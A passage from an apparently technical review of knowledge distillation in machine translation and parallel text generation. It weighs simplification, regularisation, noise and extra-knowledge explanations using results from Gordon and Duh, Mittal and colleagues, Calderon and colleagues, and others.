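Larger teachers produced data that were more complex, more faithful and less tied to the source order. Weaker students did best on simpler data. The vanilla model scored highest with the 37-million-parameter teacher, although the 218-million-parameter teacher translates better by 2.6 BLEU points. FlowSeq, another single-pass model, improved to about 22 BLEU when its teacher shrank from 65 to 37 million parameters. The Levenshtein Transformer did best with the largest teacher and roughly caught up with an autoregressive model of its own size. Even the vanilla model did not do best with the smallest teacher, presumably because the simplicity of that teacher's translations did not make up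 for their poor quality.

This is stronger evidence for the simplification explanation than anything in the 2016 experiments. Every teacher learned from the same sentence pairs as the students, so extra data can't account for the gain, and a better teacher sometimes produced a worse student. But the pattern partly follows from how capacity is defined. A student that scores well on human translations by definition copes with complex data, so we would expect it to cope with the more complex teacher outputs too. The experiment also covered only one language pair.

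The same trade-off appears when the teacher stays the same size and its data change. Zhou and colleagues repeatedly trained a new 65-million-parameter teacher on the outputs of the previous one. The teachers' own BLEU hardly changed, but their outputs became simpler and less faithful, and by the sixth round the vanilla student had gained 2 BLEU points. For the stronger Levenshtein Transformer, they instead made the data more complex and faithful through interpolation, which selects the teacher candidate closest to the human translation. This raised the student's BLEU from 26.94 to 27.32.

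A single teacher for the whole dataset may not be the best match either. Huang, Tao and colleagues used a rule to select, for each sentence, either the human translation or one of four teachers' outputs, weighing how easily the student could predict a candidate against how much it agreed with the others. This raised the score of a stronger single-pass student from 25.12 to 25.88 on English–German, and training on the mixture worked better than training on any one teacher's outputs.

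Shao, Wu and Feng (2022), in *One Reference Is Not Enough*, kept several translations of each sentence and left the choice to the student's own predictions. They trained three teachers that differed only in their random seeds. Early in training the student learned from all three translations $\mathbf{y}_1,\mathbf{y}_2,\mathbf{y}_3$ of a sentence, and later increasingly from only the one it already found most probable:

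$$L_{\max} = -\log \max_{i}\, p(\mathbf{y}_i\mid\mathbf{s})$$

If the student's output is already close to "I must leave tomorrow", the loss no longer pulls it towards "Tomorrow I must leave". A single-pass student trained with this method and reinforcement learning reached 27.60 BLEU on English–German, compared with 27.51 for an autoregressive model trained on human translations. An autoregressive model that also learned from the three teachers scored 28.04.

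### Students that can keep alternatives apart

If distillation helps because the student can't represent several translations, it should help less when the student can. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) tested such a model in *Directed Acyclic Transformer for Non-Autoregressive Machine Translation*. Their DA-Transformer predicts about eight times as many words as the source sentence has, all in parallel, and also predicts which word should follow which. Each translation is a path through these linked words. "Danke" can link to "schön" and "Vielen" to "Dank", so the output can contain both translations without mixing them.

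Training needs only one human translation per sentence. The loss sums the probabilities of all paths that produce that translation, and training mostly adjusts the paths that are already most probable. This leaves the rest of the network available for other wordings.

The table gives their English–German results for students that handle alternative translations in different ways. CTC models produce an overlong output and then delete blanks and repetitions, so they can tolerate shifts in position. Glancing training shows the student some of the correct words as hints, and fewer of them as the student improves. Some of the scores for distilled students come from earlier papers, so these students did not all have the same teacher.

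| Student | Human translations | Teacher outputs | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla single-pass | 11.79 | 19.99 | 8.2 |
| CTC | 18.42 | 25.52 | 7.1 |
| Glancing training | 19.42 | 25.21 | 5.8 |
| CTC with glancing training | 25.02 | 26.39 | 1.4 |
| DA-Transformer | 26.57 | 27.49 | 0.9 |
| Autoregressive | 28.07 | 28.54 | 0.5 |

The gain from training on teacher outputs shrinks from 8.2 points to 0.5 as the students get better at learning from human translations. On Chinese–English, the DA-Transformer with beam search and a small language model scored 24.49 when trained on human translations, 0.6 above the autoregressive model trained on the same data. Training on teacher outputs raised its score to 25.01 but made its translations less diverse.

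Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *What Have We Achieved on Non-autoregressive Translation?*, repeated the comparison with six systems on two other datasets. Training on teacher outputs raised the vanilla model's score by 7.2 BLEU on English–Romanian and 10.7 on German–English, and the DA-Transformer's by 0.1 and 0.6. It lowered the autoregressive model's score by 0.5 on English–Romanian.

BLEU may understate how much the DA-Transformer still gains from distillation. On COMET, a learned measure that agrees better with human judgement, distillation raised its German–English score from 81.1 to 83.3, while the autoregressive model's score rose only from 84.3 to 84.7. When three translators marked errors in a professional-style evaluation, the autoregressive model received an average penalty of 177, the DA-Transformer 229, and the other parallel systems between 301 and 376, even though all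 of the systems had trained on teacher outputs. One recurring fault of the DA-Transformer was repeated phrases, which BLEU easily misses.

Several later systems are trained without a teacher. *Improving Non-autoregressive Machine Translation with Error Exposure and Consistency Regularization* (2024) presents an improved version of the multi-pass Mask-Predict model. It slightly outscored the original on English–Romanian, even though only the original was trained on teacher outputs. *Multilingual Non-Autoregressive Machine Translation without Knowledge Distillation* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) extends the DA-Transformer to many languages, where distillation takes a lot of computation because it has to cover every translation direction. The extended model beat a distilled model on all three collections of language pairs (by 0.4 BLEU on one, 33.72 against 33.34) and kept more rare words.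 Because the two models also differ in architecture, the comparison shows that a parallel model can work without a teacher, but not that human targets are better for a given model. A standard autoregressive model still scored higher, at 34.57.

### Parallel language models in 2026

The same difficulty has returned with language models that fill in many words at each step. Masked diffusion models, for example, start from blanks and replace them over several rounds. Within a round, the model predicts each word independently, so it can produce "San" without the "Francisco" that should follow it. *Gumbel Distillation for Parallel Text Generation* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to use a teacher without removing the variety from the data.

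Their method starts from a known way of sampling. To draw a random word from the teacher, one can add a random number $\xi_k$ to the score $\ell_k$ of each word $k$ in the vocabulary and take the highest total:

$$y = \arg\max_k\,(\ell_k + \xi_k)$$

If the random numbers follow the Gumbel distribution, this gives exactly the teacher's probabilities. Once the numbers are fixed, the word is fixed too. Zhang, Hu and colleagues give the student these numbers as an additional input during training. One set of numbers leads to "Danke schön" and another to "Vielen Dank", so the student has one right answer for each set, and both phrases can stay in the data. To generate new text, the student starts from fresh random numbers.

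The targets need not come from the teacher. Researchers can take a human text, calculate random numbers that would have made the teacher produce it, and train the student on the text together with those numbers. On a large collection of web pages, this method improved a masked diffusion model's score on MAUVE, a measure of how closely generated text resembles human text, by 30.0%, and improved the perplexity of its output by 10.5%.

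Models that write a whole text in a single step are still much weaker. *Gumbel Straight Flow* (Kim, Doucet and colleagues, 2026) uses the same random numbers to train a student that generates 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. The student's text had a perplexity of 114.9 under a separate language model, where lower is better. Among the earlier published one-step students that the paper compares on both quality measures, the best scored 168.3, and it had learned from a parallel teacher. The new student's autoregressive teacher scored 46.5 but needed 1,024 steps. With four steps, the student improved only to 99.7.

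## Mixing teacher and human translations: a test of the simplification explanation

Autoregressive translation models need simplified data less than parallel ones do, but some still gain from teacher outputs. Since 2016, the usual explanation had been that small students lack the capacity to learn everything in the human translations. Gordon and Duh tested this explanation by training a small student on human and teacher translations together.

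If the student gains because the teacher's translations are simpler, adding the human translations back should remove the gain. If the gain has another cause, the mixture should not make the student worse, and it might help because it contains twice as many examples.

Other researchers had already trained on such mixtures to get better systems. *Neural Machine Translation from Simplified Translations* (2016) reported that an English–German student trained on teacher outputs scored 20.26 BLEU, against 19.40 for its larger teacher, and that adding the human translations improved the students further. Gordon and Duh used the mixture to study why distillation works.

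### Twice the data for a small student

The data were TED talks translated from German to English, about 2.9 million tokens of English text. The teacher was an LSTM with 9 million parameters, and the student was an LSTM with 1.4 million. The teacher's translations contained about 44,000 different words, the human translations 51,000, and the two sets together 70,000, so the mixture was more varied than the human data.

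Averaged over three runs, the student scored 25.85 BLEU when trained on human translations, 27.07 on the teacher's translations and 27.28 on both. Scores ranged from 26.94 to 27.14 with the teacher's translations alone and from 26.96 to 27.49 with the mixture, so the mixture's small advantage could be chance. However, adding the human translations didn't lower the student's average score. All the students had the same limit on training updates, so longer training can't explain the result.

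Gordon and Duh conclude that the student could fit the training sentences well enough but had difficulty generalizing to new ones.

### Training without dropout

To test this idea, they turned off dropout, a standard protection against overfitting. Dropout disables a random share of a network's units at each training step (10% here), so the network can't rely on particular units to memorise particular examples. But it also reduces the network's capacity during training. Removing it should hurt a student that overfits and may help one that doesn't.

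The table gives BLEU scores from these runs, in which Gordon and Duh trained the students longer than before. For the back-translated pairs, a second teacher generated new German versions of the human English sentences.

| Training data | 1.4m student, with dropout | 1.4m student, no dropout | 9m student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human translations | 26.79 | 25.37 | 31.75 |
| Teacher translations | 27.70 | 26.45 | 30.38 |
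| Human and teacher translations | 27.74 | 27.84 | 32.52 |
| Human, teacher and back-translated pairs | 27.87 | 28.38 | 32.99 |
| Human and the teacher's two best translations | 27.92 | 28.03 | 32.59 |

Removing dropout lowered the small student's score by 1.4 points when it trained on human translations alone and by 1.3 when it trained on teacher translations alone. It raised the score by 0.1 on the mixture and by 0.5 on the mixture with back-translated pairs added. The student therefore needed dropout when it had a single translation of each sentence, but not when it had more data.

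This is the main evidence for the regularisation explanation. Restricting the model, as dropout does, can prevent overfitting, and so can giving it more examples of a good solution. A flexible curve drawn through five noisy measurements can swing wildly between them, but it has much less freedom if it must also pass near fifty points from a decent estimate of the true relation. The teacher is a decent estimate of how German maps to English, and each of its translations is another point. Gordon and Duh argue that adding these translations suits small models better than dropout because it doesn't use up capacity.

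That argument assumes the small student is already short of capacity. This assumption is consistent with their conclusion, since a student can be short of capacity and still gain from teacher outputs for a different reason, but capacity remains part of their account.

The regularisation explanation also fits the mixture better than it fits the original recipe, which replaces human translations with teacher translations and so adds no examples. The student trained only on teacher translations still needed dropout, and Gordon and Duh suspect that it had too few examples to outline the teacher's solution. This leaves open why the small student did about a point better with teacher translations alone than with human ones. Simpler data or less noise could explain that.

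### A student as large as its teacher

Gordon and Duh also trained a network with the teacher's architecture, starting from random weights. This is common in translation research. *KD4MT* (de Gibert, Attieh and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 105 papers and found that teacher and student had the same number of parameters in almost half of them.

The large student scored 31.75 when trained on human translations, 30.38 on the teacher's translations and 32.52 on both. The 0.8-point gain from adding the teacher's translations can't come from compression. It also can't come from extra knowledge, because the teacher had learned from the same sentence pairs.

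The results for the two students give some support to the capacity explanation, though. Training on teacher translations alone helped the student with 1.4 million parameters and hurt the one with 9 million, which fits the idea that simpler data mainly help a student with limited capacity. Gordon and Duh claim only that simplification "does not explain all the results".

### Reasons to doubt that capacity is ruled out

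The small and large models differ only in vocabulary. Translation models split words into pieces, and the large model had 10,000 pieces while the small one had 500. The recurrent layers were identical, and nearly all of the large model's 7.6 million extra parameters are in tables that store 256 numbers for each piece. With so few pieces, the small student has to build many words from short fragments, which makes its sequences longer. Its weakness may therefore differ from that of a student with fewer or narrower layers.

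Gordon and Duh trained other single-layer networks, with layers of 64 to 256 units, and in each the mixture did at least as well as human translations alone. But if the simplification explanation is right, the mixture should do worse than teacher translations alone, and they did not report that comparison for these networks.

The perplexities on the training data are better evidence that the small student had enough capacity for the mixture. Without dropout, it reached a perplexity of 4.24 on human translations, 2.09 on teacher translations and 3.02 on the mixture. Two separate students, each trained on one half of the mixture, would have had a combined perplexity of about 2.98, the geometric mean of the first two figures, so one student fitted both sets almost as well as two would have. With dropout, the gap was wider, at 3.53 for the mixture against a mean of 3.25, which is consistent with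 the idea that dropout takes up capacity.

Even so, a student can fit the mixture as well as its parts without fitting either part fully. Its perplexity on human translations may stay high because people's wording is unpredictable or because the network is too small. Only a larger network with the same 500 pieces could distinguish these explanations. The 9-million-parameter model uses different pieces, so its perplexity isn't directly comparable.

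BLEU may also understate the harm from the extra variety, because it scores only the student's best output, which probably stays close to the teacher's more predictable wording. The experiment measures the benefit of extra examples minus any harm from straining the student's capacity, so a net gain doesn't show that there was no harm.

### The same comparison with Transformers

Gordon and Duh warned that their results might change with other datasets, languages and architectures. Nguyen, Joty and colleagues (2019), in *Data Diversification*, ran a similar comparison with Transformers on 160,000 sentence pairs from TED talks. From German to English, training on human translations gave 34.7 BLEU, and training on the outputs of a same-sized teacher gave 34.1. Adding the outputs of three such teachers to the human translations gave 35.9. Gordon and Duh's large student also did slightly worse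 when teacher outputs replaced the human translations and better when they were added.

Nguyen and colleagues did not find the same result for dropout. They trained a student on human translations, teacher translations and back-translated pairs. The student scored 36.5 with dropout and 32.5 without, and its advantage over training on human data alone was 1.8 points in both cases. If the extra data had replaced dropout, the advantage should have been larger without dropout. Their network was much bigger than Gordon and Duh's, and they used a dropout rate of 30% instead of 10%, so it may have needed more regularisation than the extra data could supply.

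Nguyen and colleagues explain the gain mainly by averaging. Networks that start from different random weights make different errors, and a student that learns from several of them tends to keep what they agree on. An ensemble of seven models scored 36.5, and their single student, trained with three teachers in each direction, scored 37.0. This resembles the noise explanation, except that the noise comes from training the teachers instead of from human translators. The gain disappeared, with the score falling to 34.8, when they trained the student until it gave the teachers' words an average probability of 0.86, compared with the teachers' own 0.78.

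*Distill, Adapt, Distill* (Gordon and Duh, 2020) provides the clearest evidence that capacity still matters. Gordon and Duh trained Transformers of several sizes to translate German, Russian and Chinese into English, using 28 to 51 million sentence pairs. Training on teacher outputs lowered the scores of medium-sized students by 0.2 to 0.5 BLEU, but raised those of small students by 0.6 to 1.7 and of tiny ones by 1.4 to 3.3. With so many examples, reduced overfitting is unlikely to explain the smallest students' gains.

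On the TED talks alone, with at most 180,000 pairs, the medium-sized students gained too, by 0.5 to 1.4 points, from a teacher trained on the same data. The same architecture lost points when data were plentiful, which fits the regularisation explanation. But part of the gain may come from mixing, because Gordon and Duh let each distilled student continue training on the human translations and reported the better score. This added up to 1 BLEU for some models. They also wrote that nobody had yet given definitive evidence for any of the explanations.

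### Several teacher outputs for each input

If the benefit comes from extra examples, a student should gain further from more teacher outputs for the same inputs and from outputs for new inputs. *A Systematic Study of Knowledge Distillation for Natural Language Generation* (Calderon, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2023) tested both on four tasks: summarising news articles, writing a question that a given text answers, explaining what happened between two events, and putting Shakespeare into modern English. Each task had 7,000 to 40,000 inputs with human answers and about four times as many without. The students were pretrained models with 60 million and about 100 million parameters, and their teachers had 737 million and 406 million, respectively.

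Calderon and colleagues measured how much of the gap between teacher and student each method closed. At 0% the student does as well as one trained on human answers alone, and at 100% it matches the teacher. The table gives averages over both students and four scores (BLEU, ROUGE, BERTScore and perplexity). In every row, the training data includes the human answers, and the student also learned the teacher's probabilities for each next word.

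| Training outputs | Summaries | Questions | Explanations | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human answers only | 30% | 40% | 26% | 42% |
| Plus one teacher output per input with a human answer | 33% | 31% | 28% | 49% |
| Plus one teacher output per input without one | 56% | 47% | 42% | 70% |
| Several teacher outputs per input, from beam search | 64% | 56% | 46% | 75% |
| Several teacher outputs per input, randomly sampled | 73% | 58% | 48% | 82% |

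Adding a single teacher output for each original input made little difference on average. Adding outputs for new inputs gave the largest improvement. Using several outputs per input helped further, and random samples did better on average than the more uniform outputs of beam search. The benefit from variety is hard to reconcile with the simplification explanation, because the students had between a quarter and a twelfth of their teachers' parameters and should have found varied outputs harder to learn. The results favour the regularisation explanation, although extra knowledge may also contribute, since the larger pretrained teacher provided outputs for inputs that had no human answers.

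Results were less favourable with ordinary hard targets. Students trained on one teacher output and one human answer per input, without the teacher's probabilities, closed 14% of the gap on summaries and 4% each on explanations and Shakespeare, and did worse than the baseline on questions (−9%). Worse perplexity accounts for much of these weak results, as BLEU rose in seven of the eight combinations of student and task. Calderon and colleagues found that the mixture of teacher and human answers worked better than teacher outputs alone, as Gordon and Duh had found for their large student.

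Their explanation also includes exposure bias as a possible cause. During training, a model predicts each word after the correct earlier words, but in use it continues from its own, which may contain errors. Teacher outputs are closer than human answers to what the student itself writes. To address exposure bias directly, they had the student write half of the training outputs while the teacher supplied the probabilities for each next word. This closed about 71% of the gap on average, compared with 65% when the teacher wrote all of the sampled outputs and 64% when the student did. The teacher's probabilities evidently mattered more in these runs than who wrote the text, so the results are weaker evidence about methods that use only finished teacher outputs.

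Wang and colleagues did use only finished outputs, and found that adding more of them does not by itself improve quality. Training on 5 to 40 random samples per sentence gave roughly the same quality as training on human translations or a single beam-search output. Students improved when trained on the candidates that scored highest under minimum Bayes risk decoding. Moving from one such candidate to forty added about 0.022 to the smallest English–German student's BLEURT score, but only 0.004 to that of a larger student with a different teacher. If variety made learning harder for students with limited capacity, the smallest should have gained least. But the forty candidates were chosen for agreement, so they resemble each other more than random samples do, and the students trained on them produced less varied translations than those trained on one. The students may have learned what the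 candidates had in common, which fits the noise explanation as well as the regularisation explanation.

More outputs per text also don't make up for a teacher that hasn't learned the task's style. Calderon and colleagues trained their smallest student on 3,000 questions written by GPT-4, prompted with only three examples. The student scored 11.3 BLEU with one question per text and 11.4 with five, against 17.8 when trained on human-written questions. GPT-4 itself scored 13.6. Its low BLEU probably reflects different phrasing more than bad questions, because it scored slightly higher than the student trained on human questions (37.6 against 36.4) on ROUGE, another measure of overlap with the human reference.

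## Real against synthetic targets across model sizes and dataset sizes

Gordon and Duh's Transformer results suggest that the gain from teacher outputs depends on the combination of student size and amount of data. Mittal, Hrinchuk and Kuchaiev (2023) varied both in *Leveraging Synthetic Targets for Machine Translation*. They trained students of three sizes on three amounts of data, once with human translations as targets and once with a teacher's translations.

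The students were 2×2, 6×6 and 24×6 Transformers, where the first number counts the layers that process the source sentence and the second counts the layers that generate the translation. All their layers had the same width (512 numbers per token), so the students differed only in depth. The teachers were 24×6 and translated with a beam size of four. Every student trained for 150,000 steps, so one with 0.5 million sentence pairs went through its data far more often than one with 25 million.

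Each score comes from a single run. Mittal and colleagues write that repeated runs varied very little, but they give no figures, so differences of a few tenths of a point are weak evidence. They measure quality only with BLEU, which favours conventional wording.

### A teacher with the same data and a teacher with more

For English to Russian, the teacher learned from 25 million sentence pairs from the WMT 2021 competition. The students used the same pairs or a sample of them. Each cell shows the student's BLEU after training on human targets, then on teacher outputs, with the gain in brackets.

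| Student | 0.5 million pairs | 5 million pairs | 25 million pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 17.6 → 20.9 (+3.3) | 22.6 → 23.5 (+0.9) | 23.1 → 23.9 (+0.8) |
| 6×6 | 18.0 → 22.5 (+4.5) | 24.7 → 25.7 (+1.0) | 25.3 → 25.9 (+0.6) |
| 24×6 | 18.6 → 22.9 (+4.3) | 25.7 → 26.5 (+0.8) | 26.4 → 26.4 (0.0) |

In the bottom right cell, the student has the same depth and training data as the teacher, and it gains nothing from synthetic targets. This is some evidence against the noise explanation, because a student of any size should benefit from targets without human errors. With 25 million pairs, however, a large student may average out the errors even when it trains on real targets.

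Students often gain almost nothing from distillation when they match their teachers in size and training data. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Sentence-Level or Token-Level?*, trained students with as many parameters as their teachers on the same data, so the teacher's score shows what a model of that size achieves when trained on human translations. With sentence-level distillation, students scored within 0.4 BLEU of their teachers on three datasets of 153,000 to 231,000 pairs (34.84 against 34.80 on German–English, for example). With 4.5 million English–German pairs, the student scored 0.6 lower than its teacher. Word-level distillation did better on the three small datasets, with gains of 0.7 to 1.3 points, but lost 0.9 on the large one. On the small datasets, the teacher's probabilities apparently helped equal-sized students in a way that its finished translations did not.

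Only the last column of the Russian table compares a teacher and student trained on the same data. In the first column, the teacher had learned from 50 times as many pairs as the student, so its translations could pass on patterns from the other 24.5 million. The second column suggests that this happened, because at every size, students trained on 5 million teacher translations scored slightly higher than those trained on all 25 million human ones (23.5 against 23.1, 25.7 against 25.3 and 26.5 against 26.4).

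For English to German, Mittal and colleagues used a published teacher trained on far more than the 57 million pairs available to the students. NVIDIA's *Neural Machine Translation model to translate from English to German*, which appears to describe this teacher, reports hundreds of millions of training pairs.

| Student | 0.5 million pairs | 5 million pairs | 57 million pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
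| 2×2 | 18.6 → 22.8 (+4.2) | 23.8 → 26.0 (+2.2) | 24.2 → 26.3 (+2.1) |
| 6×6 | 18.7 → 23.9 (+5.2) | 25.1 → 27.8 (+2.7) | 26.6 → 28.4 (+1.8) |
| 24×6 | 19.2 → 24.1 (+4.9) | 25.9 → 28.4 (+2.5) | 27.1 → 29.0 (+1.9) |

The 24×6 student still gains 1.9 points with all 57 million pairs, whereas the Russian 24×6 student gained nothing. With the same data, the 6×6 student trained on teacher outputs scores higher (28.4) than the much deeper 24×6 student trained on human translations (27.1).

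The extra-knowledge explanation accounts for this contrast most directly, but besides the teacher's data, the two experiments differ in target language and in how closely the student matches the teacher. NVIDIA's *NMT En* (2021) lists a layer width of 1,024 for the German teacher, twice that of the students. The 24×6 German student is therefore much smaller than its teacher despite having the same number of layers, so part of the 1.9 points may come from compression.

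Two of NVIDIA's own models roughly show how much the extra data helped. In *NVIDIA NeMo's Neural Machine Translation Systems*, Subramanian, Hrinchuk and colleagues (2021) trained a model with the German teacher's dimensions, about 500 million parameters, on 60 million pairs. It scored 32.2, 48.7 and 43.3 BLEU on the WMT tests of 2014, 2018 and 2019. The published model scored 33.0, 50.2 and 45.1, a gain of 0.8 to 1.8 points, close to the student's. The published model also trained for longer, about 700,000 steps against at most 450,000, so the extra data may not explain the whole difference.

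*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) found the same dependence in language models, measured by their loss. With teacher size, student size and the amount of student data held constant, more teacher training data made distillation more favourable than ordinary training. When the student had enough computation, ordinary training did better.

Training the teacher on more data does not guarantee a gain, though. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, one student model did worse with teacher outputs than with human translations, although its teacher had trained on about 20 million English–German pairs and the student on only 30,000. This teacher was the same size as the student and scored 0.755 BLEURT, slightly below the student trained on human translations, so the student had little to gain from its outputs. With the next larger teacher, which scored 0.801, the same student reached 0.776.

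### Size matters in opposite directions

Mittal and colleagues write in their abstract that the gap between real and synthetic targets "grows bigger with increasing limits" on the data and on the number of parameters. Their tables support the claim about data, since no student in them gains more from teacher outputs when it has more training pairs.

The part about parameters holds for the full Russian data, where the gain falls from 0.8 to 0.6 to 0.0 as students grow. But at 0.5 million pairs, the smallest student gains least in both tables. In two further experiments, each student handled three languages. From English into German, Spanish and French, with 1.5 million pairs in total, the gain rose with the student's size, from 2.4 to 3.3 to 4.3 points. In the reverse direction, it rose from 2.4 to 2.7 to 3.1. With 300 million pairs, the smallest student again gained most in both directions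 (1.2 and 1.6 points).

Limited capacity can explain only part of the gain. In all four experiments, the smallest student gained more than the larger students with the full data but less than them with the smallest dataset. If capacity were the only cause, the smallest student should have gained the most at every dataset size.

The scores with human translations suggest why. With 0.5 million Russian pairs, going from 2×2 to 24×6 improves BLEU by only 1.0 point, compared with 3.3 points with 25 million. When pairs are scarce, the lack of data limits every student about equally, so adding layers helps little. Teacher outputs ease that shortage, and a larger student can make more use of them. The 24×6 Russian student trained on 25 million human pairs scored 26.4, which can serve as a proxy for the teacher's score. At 0.5 million pairs, teacher outputs closed about 38% of the gap to that score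 for the 2×2 student and about 55% for the 24×6 student.

This fits both the extra-knowledge explanation and the regularisation explanation, since a deep network trained on few examples has the most room to overfit. The tables can't separate the two. With abundant data, the small student's size becomes the main limit, and simpler targets may then help it most. The full Russian data best support the simplification explanation here, because the teacher had no extra data. But the difference between 0.8 and 0.6 is too small to trust from single runs, so the support comes mainly from the 24×6 student not gaining at all.

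Mittal and colleagues add that small models did better with teacher outputs alone than with any proportion of human translations mixed in, but they report no scores for mixtures. This conflicts with Gordon and Duh's TED-talk result, in which a small student did at least as well on a mixture as on teacher outputs alone. Both findings may hold if human translations add less when the teacher has far more data.

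### Speech and unfamiliar subject matter

Pairs of English speech and German text are much scarcer than pairs of written sentences. Mittal and colleagues trained a model to turn English speech directly into German text, using 590,000 examples from a 2022 competition. They replaced all the human German translations with a text teacher's translations of the English transcripts. The speech model's average BLEU over seven test sets rose from 22.4 to 23.9, although the tests consisted of talks and the teacher had trained on other kinds of text. After they fine-tuned the teacher on 250,000 sentences from TED talks, the speech model reached 25.3. Adding 660,000 recordings with English transcripts but no German translations raised its score to 26.8.

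This teacher had an easier task than its student because it worked from a written transcript, while the student worked from audio. It could therefore supply good targets even for recordings that would be hard for the student.

The student's score also depended on how well the teacher was adapted to talks. Hrinchuk, Noroozi and colleagues (2022), in *NVIDIA NeMo Offline Speech Translation Systems for IWSLT 2022*, found that fine-tuning on TED talks added nearly 4 BLEU to the text models that would serve as teachers. Hrinchuk, Bataev and colleagues (2023), in *NVIDIA NeMo Offline Speech Translation Systems for IWSLT 2023*, replaced every human translation with a synthetic one and reached an average of 31.0. When they retrained on less data to meet stricter competition rules, the average fell to 29.5, and they attribute most of the drop to weaker translation models. The rules may also have reduced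 the student's own training text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the teacher's effect.

To check whether students trained on a teacher's outputs do well only on text like their training data, Mittal and colleagues tested their English–German students on TED talks, medical texts and legal texts. Teacher outputs gave better results in all nine comparisons, by 1.0 to 3.3 BLEU, and the 2×2 student gained the most on each kind of text. However, the teacher's training data probably covered these subjects better than news data would. NVIDIA's list of that training data includes a corpus of documents from the European Medicines Agency.

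Teacher outputs did some harm when Mittal and colleagues fine-tuned students that could already translate. They first trained English–German students on WMT data with either real or synthetic targets, then fine-tuned them on TED talks. The table shows BLEU scores on TED talks. Unlike the general teacher, the adapted teacher had trained on talks.

| First training on | Fine-tuning on | 2×2 | 6×6 | 24×6 |
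|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human targets | human targets | 30.9 | 33.6 | 34.5 |
| Human targets | general teacher's outputs | 30.9 | 32.6 | 33.7 |
| Human targets | adapted teacher's outputs | 32.5 | 34.1 | 35.5 |
| Teacher outputs | human targets | 32.4 | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Teacher outputs | general teacher's outputs | 32.0 | 33.3 | 33.6 |
| Teacher outputs | adapted teacher's outputs | 33.4 | 35.1 | 35.6 |

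Students fine-tuned on the general teacher's translations scored up to 1.3 points lower than students fine-tuned on human translations, with one tie. But the same translations from the teacher raised scores by 3.5 to 4.9 points for students that started from random weights and trained only on the talks. Those students had to learn German, which the general teacher could teach them. Students that had already trained on millions of pairs mainly needed to learn how people translate talks, and human translations were better for that.

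The adapted teacher had learned both, and training on its outputs beat training on human targets in all six comparisons. Using teacher outputs in both stages, with an adapted teacher in the second, gave the best score at every size. Gordon and Duh had recommended this setup for small models in specialised fields, after testing several configurations in three languages.

### Is the student better because it is more certain?

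In one of several diagnostics on the cause of the gain, Mittal and colleagues found that the 6×6 German student's training loss was lower and steadier with teacher outputs than with human targets. We would expect this from more predictable text whether or not the student learns to translate better, because the lowest loss any model can reach depends on how predictable the targets are.

Mittal and colleagues also compared students under top-k sampling, which picks each word at random from the $k$ most probable. Larger values of $k$ let in less probable words and lower BLEU, but BLEU fell less for the student trained on teacher outputs. Predictive entropy, the average uncertainty about the next word, was about 2.4 for students trained on human translations and about 1.8 for those trained on teacher outputs. They conclude that teacher outputs reduce the noise in human translations and that the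 resulting certainty makes students better and more robust.

The students are more certain, as Kim and Rush had already found by a different measure, but the measurements don't show that certainty improves translation. In Russian, the 24×6 student's entropy fell from 2.3 to 1.9. Mittal and colleagues don't state whether that student trained on all 25 million pairs, but if it did, it became more certain without gaining any BLEU. For the smaller Russian students, entropy fell more and BLEU rose more. The German results don't follow this pattern. Entropy fell most for the 24×6 student (0.8, against 0.6 for the others), but the 2×2 student gained slightly more BLEU.

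The low-resource results of Galiano-Jiménez and colleagues are also evidence against certainty being the general cause. Their students sometimes learned more from varied translations than from uniform ones, even though the varied translations were individually worse. For English to Swahili, the teacher scored 51.3 with one sampling method and 59.2 with beam search on chrF++, a measure of overlapping characters and words.

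### Changing the targets halfway through training

Teacher outputs may also help because they are easier to learn from and so lead training to a better solution, which might remain useful after training stops using them. To test this, Mittal and colleagues trained some students on teacher outputs for the first half of the steps and on human translations for the second half, and trained others in the opposite order. They did this for German, for Russian and for several target languages at once. BLEU dropped immediately after the switch to human translations and rose immediately after the switch to teacher outputs.

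They reason that a better starting point should not have hurt the student, because the test sentences resemble the human data more than the teacher's outputs. Since it did hurt, they conclude that easier optimisation can't be the explanation.

The experiment shows that much of the gain lasts only while the student keeps training on teacher outputs. But it does not distinguish among the other explanations, because nearly all of them predict the same drop. Human translations would bring back the variety that is hard for a small student to learn, the mistakes of individual translators, and the patterns that need more data to learn. The speed of the change suggests that the students mostly switched to a different style of wording, since a network is unlikely to gain or lose much knowledge of German in a few steps.

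A drop after the switch also doesn't rule out a head start, because the plotted runs include no student trained on human translations throughout for comparison. The fine-tuning table has a comparison of this kind. Students trained first on teacher outputs and then on human translations of talks scored 1.5, 0.2 and 0.4 points higher than those trained on human translations in both stages, so some benefit from the teacher remained after the change of targets. Because the German teacher had extra data, what remained may have been its knowledge rather than a better-optimised starting point.

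Wang and colleagues tried a similar change with two teachers, using their smallest English–German student. When the student learned from the stronger teacher first and the weaker one second, it scored 0.7134 BLEURT, the same as with the weaker teacher alone. In the opposite order, it scored 0.7179. The final targets largely determined the result here too, although the slightly higher score in the second order suggests that early training can have a lasting effect. A larger student did not benefit from either order.

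## Image and text models trained on a fraction of the teacher's data

In Mittal and colleagues' experiments, student translation models gained most from a teacher when they had only a small part of its training data. But they learned from the teacher's finished translations, and each score came from a single run. *Testing Knowledge Distillation Theories with Dataset Size* (Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues, 2024) found the same tendency in image classifiers and language models trained on soft targets. The expanded version, *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, repeats each experiment with five random seeds.

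They first train a teacher on the dataset's labels, which are the ground truth in classification. Then they train two students with the same architecture, settings and inputs, one on the labels and the other on the teacher's probabilities. They vary the number of training examples for the students from a small fraction of the teacher's to the same number and, on one dataset, up to twenty times as many.

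The table gives results for CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories, and CIFAR-10, which has ten. On CIFAR-100, the teacher and students are all ResNet-18 networks with 11.5 million parameters, so the teacher has no advantage in size. The "labels" columns give accuracy in per cent, and the other columns give the percentage points that label smoothing (explained below) and distillation add.

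| Share of the teacher's data | CIFAR-100, labels | Smoothing | Distillation | CIFAR-10, labels | Smoothing | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12.4 | +0.5 | +9.8 | 56.9 | −0.7 | +4.7 |
| 10% | 35.4 | +0.4 | +25.5 | 74.2 | −0.8 | +6.0 |
| 20% | 53.2 | +0.5 | +16.7 | 78.8 | −0.2 | +4.8 |
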